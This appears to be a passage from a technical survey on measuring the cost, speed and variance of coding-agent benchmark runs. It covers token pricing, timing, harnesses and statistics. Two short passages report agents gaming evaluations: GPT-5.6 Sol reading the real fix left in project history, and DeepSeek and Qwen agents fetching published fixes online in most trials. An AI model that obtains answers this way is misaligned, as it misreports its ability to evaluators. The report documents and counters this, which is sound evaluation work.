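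Running all 64 tasks on self-hosted models cost between $9 and $45, depending on the model and the harness. imec estimates that the same workload would cost around $98 at Anthropic's token prices. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the self-hosted models solved between 28 and 33 of the tasks, while the frontier model in imec's earlier study of the same tasks, *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, solved 40.

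imec also says that the cost of a resolved task ranges from $0.35 to $0.70. Those figures come from dividing the GLM-5.3-Flash bills by all 64 tasks. Dividing by the 33 and 32 tasks that the agents solved gives about $0.69 and $1.41.

The low bills depend on keeping the hardware busy. In the cheapest case, an average of seven agents shared the GPU, so trials totaling 14.5 hours finished in 2.07 hours. Renting the same GPU around the clock costs $109 a day. A team that runs only one batch of 64 tasks a day pays $109 for that batch, more than the $98 it would pay to use a stronger model billed by the token. Ten batches a day would take almost 21 hours and cost about $11 each.

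*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) instead measures how many tokens per second a GPU can read and generate, uses those speeds to convert each trial's tokens into GPU time, and multiplies that time by an hourly price. This method leaves out idle time, so it gives the cost of a GPU that always has work to do. Its hourly price for an H200 is also lower, at $3.49, which is 23% below imec's.

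### Where the money goes

In April 2026, Bai and colleagues published the most detailed breakdown of a coding agent's spending. They ran eight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, four times per task, using the OpenHands harness. On average, a task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation about code, mostly because of repeated input.

Researchers divided each trial of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, into five phases, from setup to final checks. Cached input was the largest expense in every phase. In one trial they examined closely, the cost of cached input rose slowly and steadily, while sudden jumps in cost came from new material, such as a file the agent opened, test results or a script it wrote.

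In the study, the most expensive of the four runs on a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and cost about twice as much. The study is often cited for the claim that an agent's token use can vary 30-fold on the same task, but that figure is an extreme. A budget based on it would be far too cautious for ordinary work, though a spending limit on each trial is still sensible protection against the rare extreme case.

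Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, but about two million for Kimi-K2.

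A buyer can only roughly predict the cost of a task from its difficulty. Human experts had estimated how long each task would take a developer, and these estimates correlated modestly with token use (Kendall's tau of 0.32, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly). About 7% of the tasks that the experts thought would take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to estimate their own token use in advance, the agents also did poorly. Their estimates were systematically too low, and the correlation with the true figure was at most 0.39. For two of the older models, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task itself.

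All eight models date from 2025, but newer data show a similar pattern for cached input. Park and colleagues analyzed more than 18,000 recorded sessions of people using Claude Code and Codex, along with several thousand benchmark trials. As the history grew, cached input rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one group and from 30% to 73% in the other. The recorded sessions averaged 84 to 87 steps and were two to three times as long as the benchmark trials. Benchmarks therefore probably understate cached input's share of a real user's bill.

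Much of that rereading may be unnecessary. In the benchmark trials, the agents later referred to only 27% of the text their tools had returned. This figure may underestimate how much was useful, because Park and colleagues counted a line as used only if a value from it, such as a file path or a number, appeared again. An agent can learn from a line it never mentions, for instance by ruling out a possible cause of a bug.

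#### Spending in a team of agents

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens ChatDev, the multi-role system compared with MetaGPT in the previous section, used at each stage of work. Across 30 small programming tasks run with GPT-5, ChatDev used 59.4% of its tokens on code review, in which a reviewer and a programmer pass the code back and forth. It used 8.6% on writing the initial code and 2.4% on design.

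These are shares of tokens, and the shares of cost are different. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, and reasoning and other output made up the remaining 46%. At the GPT-5 prices above, without caching, an output token costs eight times as much as an input token, so input would account for only about 13% of the bill. Code review would still be by far the most expensive stage, but it would cost only about four times as much as the initial coding, despite using almost seven times as many tokens, because coding consists almost entirely of output.

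The study covers one system, one model and 30 tasks, some as simple as generating Fibonacci numbers. It is good evidence that checking and revising can cost more than writing, but not that the share would be 59% in a different harness.

### Why the model with the lower price can cost more

Buyers often compare models by their price per token. This works only if the models use similar numbers of tokens, and they don't.

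In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built TraceDev, measured how often the model with the lower listed price costs more to run. They defined listed price as input price plus output price and compared eight models in pairs on the same tasks. The first version of the paper, from March, covered nine sets of questions that a model answers in one call, and the model with the lower listed price cost more in 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%). The second version, from May, covered 12 sets, some of them agent tasks, and the share was 32% of 336 comparisons.

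On one math problem from the first version, the model with the lower token price cost more because it used more reasoning tokens. Output tokens cost $14 per million for GPT-5.2 and $3 per million for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models answered correctly, with explanations of similar length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. Including the visible answers, GPT-5.2's output cost 1.4 cents and Gemini 3 Flash's cost 3.7 cents.

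In programming, too, models with lower listed prices sometimes cost more to run. On 962 competition problems, Gemini 3 Flash cost $163, Claude Opus 4.6 $77 and GPT-5.2 $51, although Opus's listed price was more than eight times Gemini's. When Chen and colleagues recalculated all the bills without charging for reasoning tokens, the average number of these reversals per set of questions fell from 6.1 to 1.8, out of 28 pairs of models.

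The paper's most striking number, a 28-fold reversal, deserves less weight because it compares Gemini 3 Flash, whose extended reasoning was always on, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran without it. Among models that all used extended reasoning, the largest example Chen and colleagues give is about sixfold.

For agents, the second version adds the number of turns as another cause, since one model may take up to ten times as many as another on the same task. The formula for total input shows why extra turns are so expensive. Suppose a second model's prices are all half those in the 50-step example, but it needs 100 steps. With caching, the run costs $2.29, which is 48% more than the first model's $1.55.

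The one-in-three figure depends partly on how Chen and colleagues define the listed price. They add the input and output prices, which gives the two equal weight, but the 50-step trial has 118 input tokens for each output token, and most of the input tokens are cached. Weighting the prices by a coding agent's typical token use might produce fewer reversals. But the definition can't explain every case, because Gemini 3 Flash had lower input and output prices than GPT-5.2 and still cost more overall.

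### Reasoning settings

The cost of running the same model at the same prices also depends on how much reasoning it does, which most providers let users choose. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested this setting on SWE-Bench Pro with a fixed harness. They looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so that extra effort could not increase the number of tasks solved. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

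Longer reasoning was only part of the reason. The average number of calls rose by a factor of 1.9, from 14.7 to 28.4, and the input charge rose by a factor of 3.5, from $0.17 to $0.60. That is close to the increase expected if the input charge grows with the square of the number of calls.

Some of the additional spending may have gone on finding the answer instead of working it out, because the project files still contained the history of later changes, including the real fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 75% of tasks at extra high effort, compared with 16% at low effort. Sun and colleagues also ran each task only once at each effort level.

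Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money. On one set of tasks, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as it did at low effort. It used less reasoning per call but made 21.5 calls on average, compared with 5.4 at low effort.

In a July 2026 test by Moon, calls to Claude Sonnet 5 cost more when they explicitly asked for high effort than when they left the effort setting out, even though Anthropic's documentation gives high effort as the default. The test made 300 calls on 30 competition math problems, half with the setting and half without. Calls that asked for high effort cost $0.080 on average and the others $0.070, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy was 92.7% with the setting and 91.3% without it, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

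The median costs were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the 15% gap came from the expensive calls. Moon also sent the high-effort request first in every pair, so the order of the requests or a temporary change in the service could have contributed. The result therefore doesn't establish that naming the default setting raises the price by that much.

Moon's survey of default settings is more useful for comparing agents. The GPT-5.6 models used medium effort when a request didn't specify a level. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all default to high effort, but Opus 4.8 has extended thinking off by default. A study that uses "default settings" for all its models therefore doesn't hold the amount of reasoning constant, and it should report each model's setting.

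### Why token counts from different models are not comparable

A tokenizer is software that splits text into tokens using a fixed list of text pieces, and different model families use different tokenizers. If a tokenizer's list includes a long function name or a run of spaces as one piece, that text takes one token, while another tokenizer may need several.

Suppose two models read the same 300,000 characters of code. The first model's tokenizer averages four characters per token and the second's averages three, so the first model reads 75,000 tokens and the second reads 100,000, a third more for the same text. If the price is $3 per million tokens for the first model and $2.50 for the second, the second model's price is 17% lower, but this input costs 25 cents with the second model and 22.5 cents with the first.

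Tokenizer differences affect any comparison of tokens across models, including tokens per line of code. Bai and colleagues report that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. They took the counts from each provider, so an unknown part of the difference may come from the tokenizers. GPT-5 also opened and edited fewer files than the costlier models, so behavior must explain some of the difference. Dollar costs don't have this problem, because each provider applies its own price to its own count.

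Researchers who need to compare amounts of text can count characters or run all the text through one tokenizer. Park and colleagues ran each harness's fixed instructions and tool definitions through GPT-6 Luna's tokenizer and got about 12,800 tokens for Claude Code and 11,400 for Codex. Liu and Han's figure for Claude Code was 16,600. The two teams may have tested different versions or included different tools, so the gap can't be attributed to tokenizers alone. Researchers also can't run hidden reasoning through a common tokenizer, because providers report the number of reasoning tokens they billed but don't release the text.

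## Measuring how long a run takes

Token counts account for most of an agent's bill but less of its elapsed time, which also depends on the provider's servers, the machine that runs the tests and the number of trials running at once. An evaluator who records only when a trial started and ended can't tell whether the agent or the server made it slow.

### Dividing elapsed time

A trial's elapsed time consists of model generation, tool execution and waiting. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) gives a simple formula for one model call:

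time of a call = delay before the first token + (output tokens ÷ generation speed)

Tool time is the sum of the times of all the tool calls, if they run one after another.

In the 50-step trial from the previous section, the model generates 500 tokens per step. If the first token arrives after 3 seconds and the rest follow at 50 tokens a second, each call takes 13 seconds and all 50 calls take 650 seconds. Suppose the agent also runs 45 commands that take one second each and runs the test suite four times at two minutes each. The tools add 525 seconds, for a total of 1,175 seconds, or just under 20 minutes. Doubling the generation speed would save 250 seconds, and doubling the speed of the test suite would save 240 seconds.

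The agent determines how many tokens it generates and which commands it runs, but other parts of the system determine how long each token and command takes.

| Part of the time | What to log | What it depends on, apart from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | Request sent, first token received | Provider's queue and servers |
| Generation | First and last token received | Provider's speed |
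| Tool execution | Command started, command ended | Test machine |
| Tool overhead | Tool request to result, minus execution | Harness, permission prompts |
| Rate-limit waits | Refused request, successful retry | Provider's quota, number of trials at once |
| Background jobs | Job started, job ended, each check on it | Test machine, harness |
| Start-up | Container requested, first model call | Test machine |

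A rate limit is a cap on how much a customer may send in a given period. An evaluator who runs 100 trials at once may hit the cap and slow every trial, even though the agent itself is no slower. Artificial Analysis includes time spent waiting for model responses in its index's execution times, so an agent looks slower when the model provider is congested.

Coding agents already log much of the data needed to time a run. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed timings from the session logs that Claude Code and Codex keep by default, in which every event has a timestamp. Codex also logs how long most commands ran. Subtracting those running times from the time between request and result left 77.8 of 418.1 hours as overhead, which the researchers think came partly from permission prompts.

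### How the parts compare in practice

Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers. The average request took 4.3 minutes and the median 38 seconds. Tools accounted for 59.8% of the response time and the model for 41.0%, presumably with a little overlap. Only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of tool time. Over whole sessions, the agent spent 92.3% of the time waiting for its user, so session length is a very poor measure of the agent's speed.

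The 59.8% probably overstates the time that commands took. Tool calls in these logs include questions to the user and calls to subagents, whose time is mostly model time. The developers also used the agents for systems research, which may involve longer jobs than ordinary programming.

The pattern is different in benchmark trials, where start-up can take a large share of the time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) timed Claude Code on 144 trials with two models. Start-up took 31% to 48% of the total time, the model 40% to 45%, and tools 13% to 24%. Start-up was slow mainly because each task came in a container image, a packaged copy of the project and its software, that averaged 3.5 GB. Including start-up would make the reported times 1.4 to 1.9 times as long. Running tests took the largest share of the time spent on commands.

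The model's share can be even higher. It was 99.87% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in *JS$^2$* (2026), and 71% to 98% across the workloads in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026). But in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues gave agents scientific tasks that required running specialist models, and executing code took most of the time. A split measured on one workload therefore doesn't carry over to another.

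### Three models in three harnesses

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents spend their time on at a larger scale. It repairs or removes 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of them. When scores are this high, agents finish nearly the same set of tasks, so their times are easier to compare fairly.

The researchers ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. They then classified each step by its activity and added up the time.

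| Model | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Solved in Pi | Solved in OpenCode | Share of wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 30–58% on testing, building and linting |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 30–42% on testing, building and linting |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 42–51% on reading and searching |

Dan and colleagues conclude that the model, not the tools, determines how a run's time is divided. The figures support this only in part, because GLM-5.3 spent almost twice as large a share of its time on testing and building in one harness as in another.

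These shares also can't be compared directly with those from Zhu and colleagues, because a testing step includes both the time the model took to write the test command and the time the tests took to run. The split therefore shows what the agent was working on, but not whether the provider or the test machine was slow.

The mini-SWE-agent harness kills any command after 30 seconds, which directly affects how long a run takes. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit. In mini-SWE-agent, an agent has to start a longer test suite as a background job and keep checking whether it has finished. A four-minute suite could require eight or more checks, and if each one is a separate model call, the harness resends the whole history every time. Dan and colleagues chart this waiting time separately.

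The limit did not clearly reduce the number of solved tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent as in the other two harnesses, and Inkling solved more there than in Pi. The limit's effect on token use is less clear. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

### Agents working in parallel

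When several agents work at once, elapsed time depends on the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, often called the critical path, while cost depends on the total work done by all the agents.

Suppose a main agent plans a change for 4 minutes and hands parts of it to four subagents, which take 6, 8, 10 and 20 minutes. The main agent then combines the results and runs the tests for 6 minutes.

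- Elapsed time is 4 + 20 + 6 = 30 minutes.
- Total work is 4 + (6 + 8 + 10 + 20) + 6 = 54 minutes.

If a minute of agent work costs 10 cents, the trial costs $5.40. One agent doing all the work would take 54 minutes and cost the same. In practice the team would probably cost more, since each subagent needs its own instructions and may reread files that the others have read.

Making the 10-minute subagent twice as fast saves 50 cents but no elapsed time. Splitting the 20-minute job evenly between two subagents cuts elapsed time to 20 minutes but saves no money. Dependencies between subagents can also increase elapsed time. If the 20-minute subagent can't start until the 8-minute one has finished, the trial takes 38 minutes.

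An evaluator can also run separate trials in parallel, which shortens the whole run but not each trial. For Claude Code with Qwen3.8-27B, imec reports 13.9 resolved tasks an hour, based on the 2.26 hours it took to run all 64 trials in parallel. That rate is the right measure for sizing a server, but the average trial time, about 16 minutes, is more useful to a developer waiting for one result.

### Time limits and unfinished trials

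Most evaluations stop a trial after a fixed time, such as the 1,800 seconds (30 minutes) that DevAI allows. A trial stopped at the limit would have taken longer to finish, by an unknown amount. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. *SATzilla* (2011), a study of programs that solve logic problems, treats the limit as a lower bound on the true time.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with a 30-minute limit. It solves seven, after 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 and 27 minutes, and the evaluator stops the other three. Without the limit, those three would have taken 45, 70 and 125 minutes.

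| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the solved trials | 15.4 min |
| Mean with stopped trials counted as 30 minutes | 19.8 min |
| True mean without a limit | 34.8 min |
| Median of all ten | 19.5 min |
| Solved within 10, 20 and 30 minutes | 20%, 50%, 70% |
| PAR-2 | 28.8 min |

The first two means are both far too low. The median is correct because it doesn't depend on how long the stopped trials would have taken. If the agent had solved fewer than half of the tasks, though, an evaluator could say only that the median was over 30 minutes. The median also ignores how long the slower half of the trials took. *ParamILS* (2014) reports that tuning solvers to minimize median time produced versions that timed out on a large minority of problems.

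The share of tasks solved by each point in time is the most informative summary, and it requires no assumption about the stopped trials. This agent, for example, solves half of the tasks within 20 minutes.

PAR-2 (penalized average runtime with a factor of two) is useful when a ranking needs a single number. Competitions between automated solvers use it. It averages the times for all problems, counting each solved problem at its actual time and each unsolved one at twice the time limit. *The QBF Gallery 2023* (2026), which compared solvers for a class of logic formulas, used a limit of 900 seconds, so each unsolved formula counted as 1,800 seconds. In the example above, PAR-2 is (108 + 3 × 60) ÷ 10 = 28.8 minutes.

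The factor of two is a convention, not an estimate of how long the stopped trials needed. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) calls it arbitrary and points out that a higher time limit can lower the score. If the three stopped trials had each needed 31 minutes, raising the limit by one minute would have cut PAR-2 from 28.8 to 20.1.

The factor can also change a ranking. Suppose agent C solves nine of ten tasks in 25 minutes each, agent D solves seven in 10 minutes each, and all other trials are stopped at a 30-minute limit. D is ahead on PAR-2, with 25 minutes to C's 28.5, but C is ahead when the factor is ten, with 52.5 minutes to D's 97. The factor can also change the ratio between systems without changing their order. In *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026), the best method was 3.6 times as fast as the worst with a factor of one,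 4.4 times with a factor of two and 5.3 times with a factor of ten.

Coding agents often stop before the time limit with a wrong answer. Such a trial has no time to solution, but it isn't censored, because more time would not have helped. Counting it as twice the time limit, as *AutoSAT* (2024) does when a solver returns no result, prevents an agent that fails quickly from looking fast.

#### What happens at the limit

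The rule for stopped trials affects scores as well as times. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever change existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks and passed 65 of them. Artificial Analysis gives such attempts zero, which would have lowered Gemini's solve rate from 94.9% to about 85%.

In their comparison of harnesses, Dan and colleagues repeated any trial that reached the 50-minute limit without passing, and counted the second attempt. Timing only the counted attempts would leave out the 50 minutes spent on the first attempt at each repeated trial.

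Dropping stuck trials can also greatly understate how long a run takes. In imec's tests, one or two agents in the Pi harness kept getting stuck, and the software killed them after four hours. imec based its figures for Pi on runs without this fault. For Qwen3.8-27B, those runs averaged 14.5 minutes per task, and the whole batch of 64 trials took 2.24 hours. If one of those trials had lasted four hours, the average would have risen to about 18 minutes and the batch would have taken at least four hours.

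A long time limit avoids most of these problems. Terminal-Bench has allowed eight hours for every task since version 4.0, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. But a stuck agent can keep spending money for the full eight hours.

### Machine resources and provider speed

Too little memory or a slow processor can slow an agent down or make it fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. At the strictest level, the system killed a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory, and at the loosest there was no cap.

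As the resource limits loosened, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, and the solve rate rose by 6 percentage points (p < 0.01). Loosening the limits to three times the recommended resources cut errors to 2.1% but did not detectably change the solve rate (p = 0.40), because most of the agents that crashed were not on track to solve their tasks. Beyond that point, the solve rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use new approaches, such as installing a large set of data-science packages instead of writing the mathematics themselves.

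The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten trials each. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It also recommends specifying both the memory guaranteed to each task and the higher limit at which the system kills the task. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and it now requires new trials whenever those resources change.

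Running many trials on one machine can cause the same shortage. Zheng and colleagues found that memory ran out before processing power did. Each of their trials peaked at 2 to 4 GB, so a machine with 128 GB could hold 32 to 64 of them if they all peaked at once.

Provider speed varies too. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores changed with the time of day, probably because response times did, but they did not measure the effect. One likely cause is queueing. According to *JS$^2$*, as more requests arrive at once, the main delay in a model call shifts from generating text to waiting in a queue.

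*When your Codex allowance runs out, use an API key* (2026), by the company WorkOS, compares how long GPT-5.6 Sol takes to do a long programming task through OpenAI's API and through a Codex subscription. WorkOS staff ran the task ten times each way, alternating so that the time of day affected both equally. The median time was 1,296 seconds through the API and 1,971 through the subscription. The two routes used similar numbers of tokens, and graders who didn't know which route had been used found no difference in quality.

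The test covered one task, one account and five days in August 2026, so the 52% gap may not hold elsewhere. But the gap is larger than many differences between agents. Someone who tested one agent through a subscription and another through the API could easily conclude that the second agent was faster, when the difference came from how fast the provider served the model.

### Paying for speed

Providers also sell faster output. Anthropic's fast mode runs the same model at up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, according to its *Fast mode* page. For Claude Opus 5.5, it costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard rates in Anthropic's *Pricing*. At launch in early 2026, fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. OpenAI also advertises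 speeds up to 2.5 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Fast mode for API Customers*.

When a model generates 2.5 times as fast, the agent speeds up by less than that, because test suites take as long as before. If the model accounts for 41% of the time, as in the sessions from Zhu and colleagues, a 10-minute request would still take about 7.5 minutes. The saving from Anthropic's fast mode would be smaller, because it is not designed to shorten the delay before the first token.

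WorkOS tested the standard and fast services on both routes, with four runs of each. It calculated the costs from published prices.

| Route and speed | Median time | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| API, fast | 1,052 s | $20.36 |
| API, standard | 1,544 s | $10.73 |
| Codex credits, fast | 1,569 s | $29.84 |
| Codex credits, standard | 2,230 s | $13.26 |

On the API, the fast service saved about eight minutes for an extra $9.63, or roughly $70 per hour saved. That may be worth paying when somebody is waiting for the result, but hardly for an overnight job. Fast mode on Codex credits was poor value in this test, since the standard API took about the same time for a third of the cost.

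A customer who requests fast service may not always get it. OpenAI may move some traffic to standard speed when a customer's use rises quickly. Anthropic normally returns an error when a customer exceeds the fast-mode limit, and its software then waits and retries, which adds to elapsed time. Anthropic's responses include a field with the speed used, which evaluators should save.

### The minimum to record

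A published time needs at least these details:

- **Date:** when the trials ran, including the time of day.
- **Provider:** the company that served the model, the route (API, subscription or own hardware) and the speed tier.
- **Region:** where the provider's servers and the test machine were, if known, since distance adds a delay to every call.
- **Concurrency:** how many trials ran at once, and how many subagents each could start.
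- **Hardware:** processors, guaranteed memory and the level at which the system kills a task. For Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every task had 8 CPUs and 16 GB of memory.
- **Limits:** the maximum time for a trial and for a single command, any rate limits, the number of trials that reached each limit, and how the evaluator scored and timed them.

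## Repeating runs and keeping other conditions fixed

An agent can solve 62% of a benchmark's tasks in one run and 59% in the next, even when nothing has changed. An evaluator needs to know how much the same agent's results vary from run to run before attributing a difference in solve rate, cost or time to an agent's design.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 trials. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely token.

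The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model, Qwen3-32B, solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best, so comparing two runs of the same agent could have shown a five-point improvement that didn't exist. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero and 0.7 to 1.5 at the normal settings. Servers round and combine numbers slightly differently from one request to the next, which is enough to change an occasional token.

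A single different token can change whether an attempt succeeds. In two attempts at a task from the web framework Django, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. One attempt then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs of each agent a comparison needs:

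n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Those numbers don't apply to every agent. The models in the study solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks, and a stronger model may have fewer outcomes that change between runs. When Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 three times on 45 hard tasks, an average of 4.4% of outcomes differed between two runs. For the models outside the Claude Opus family, the median was 15.6%. Repeating the same tasks also can't show whether the agent would do equally well on other tasks.

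### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents should attempt the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. The evaluator can then look only at the tasks on which their outcomes differ. Suppose agents A and B each attempt 50 tasks once:

| | B solved it | B failed it |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 28 | 8 |
| A failed it | 2 | 12 |

Of 50 tasks, A solved 36 (72%) and B solved 30 (60%). Both agents got the same result on 40 tasks, which don't help decide which agent is better. Of the other ten, A solved eight and B solved two. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to solve any of these ten, and a split of 8 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would happen 11% of the time. A's 12-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better agent.

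Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's exact test. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. That requires at least six tasks on which the two agents' outcomes differ, even if all of them favor the same agent.

Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. In the example, the standard error of the 12-point difference is 6.1 points, compared with 9.4 if the evaluator treats the two sets of results as unrelated. With several runs per agent, the evaluator can average each agent's outcomes on each task and then compare the averages task by task.

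In Liu and Han's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 372 of 391 tasks in Claude Code and 364 in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 11 tasks only in Claude Code and 3 only in mini-SWE-agent. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time. But Liu and Han compared three pairs of harnesses, which gave them three chances of a false alarm, and correcting for that raises the figure to 17%.

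### Swapping the harness against running it again

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness alters more outcomes than rerunning the same one, using seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They gave every harness the same limit of 300 model calls, cut off internet access and left most other settings at their defaults. Every model attempted the 45 tasks that human experts had rated as taking more than an hour, and four models also attempted the other 447.

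| What changed between two runs | Outcomes that differed (median) | Overlap in files edited (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

On the 45 hard tasks, no harness consistently had the highest solve rate. Each led on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the lead on the seventh. No harness was reliably better on particular tasks in this set either. Liu and Han looked at 12 cases in which, in both runs, one of two harnesses solved a task and the other didn't. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and a different one solved it each time in the other seven.

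The harness may still have an effect even though both figures are 13%, because they count changed outcomes without regard to direction. If a rerun changes 13% of outcomes, about half of those become successes and half become failures. A better harness might also change 13%, turning 8% of all outcomes into successes and 5% into failures, which would raise the success rate by 3 points.

The larger set of tasks gives better evidence on this. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Comparisons on a single model are less precise. With 445 scored tasks and one run per harness, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. With 45 tasks, it has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 13 points, because two runs disagree on only about six tasks.

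Running an evaluation only once can give misleading results, even with many tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the best and worst harnesses scored only 0.2 points apart on the first run. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference even after correction. Over both runs, the gap between the two was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some harness effects did look real, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two on the larger set. The likely cause is a cap on the length of a single response. Claude Code usually prompted the model to continue when a response hit the cap. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its trials ended at the cap; 33 of them failed. With a higher cap, successes rose from 86 to 99 in 146 trials, though chance could explain that gain (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash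 on the hard tasks, OpenCode was instead 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. In the tests by Dan and colleagues described earlier, the harness likewise made a large difference with only one of three models.

### Why the same model costs more in one harness

The effect of the harness on cost also depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 3% more per trial than the cheapest with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, and 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next.

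These differences come from the preamble the harness sends with every call, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of calls the model makes. The table shows all three for GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks.

| | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, in tokens | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Model's own text added to the history, tokens per trial | 58,359 | 1,715 | 21,900 |
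| Tool results added to the history, tokens per trial | 31,557 | 44,871 | 16,781 |
| Calls per trial | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Average input per call, in tokens | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
| Cost per trial, first run (yuan) | 1.81 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Solved in two runs, out of 90 trials | 41 | 38 | 36 |

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent made similar numbers of calls, so most of the cost difference came from the input per call. Claude Code's longer preamble accounts for about 16,000 of the extra 29,000 tokens. Most of the rest is text the model had written, apparently including its reasoning, which Claude Code keeps in the history. The gap between 41 and 36 solved trials could be due to chance.

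The formula for total input also explains why mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash despite its short preamble. Claude Code made 104 calls, with a first prompt of about 17,100 tokens and a history that grew by about 1,308 tokens per call, so its total input is 104 × 17,100 + 1,308 × (104 × 103 ÷ 2) ≈ 8.8 million tokens. mini-SWE-agent made 141 calls, with a first prompt of about 1,400 tokens and growth of 1,037 per call, which gives about 10.4 million. With only 104 calls, it would have used about 5.7 million, so the additional 37 calls added far more tokens than the short preamble saved.

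### Keeping the solutions out of reach

Liu and Han cut off internet access because agents in their early runs had fetched the project's published fix. This happened in 312 of 439 trials (71%) with DeepSeek and Qwen models and in 4 of 445 trials with Claude models. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen trials that Liu and Han could score, agents that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network.

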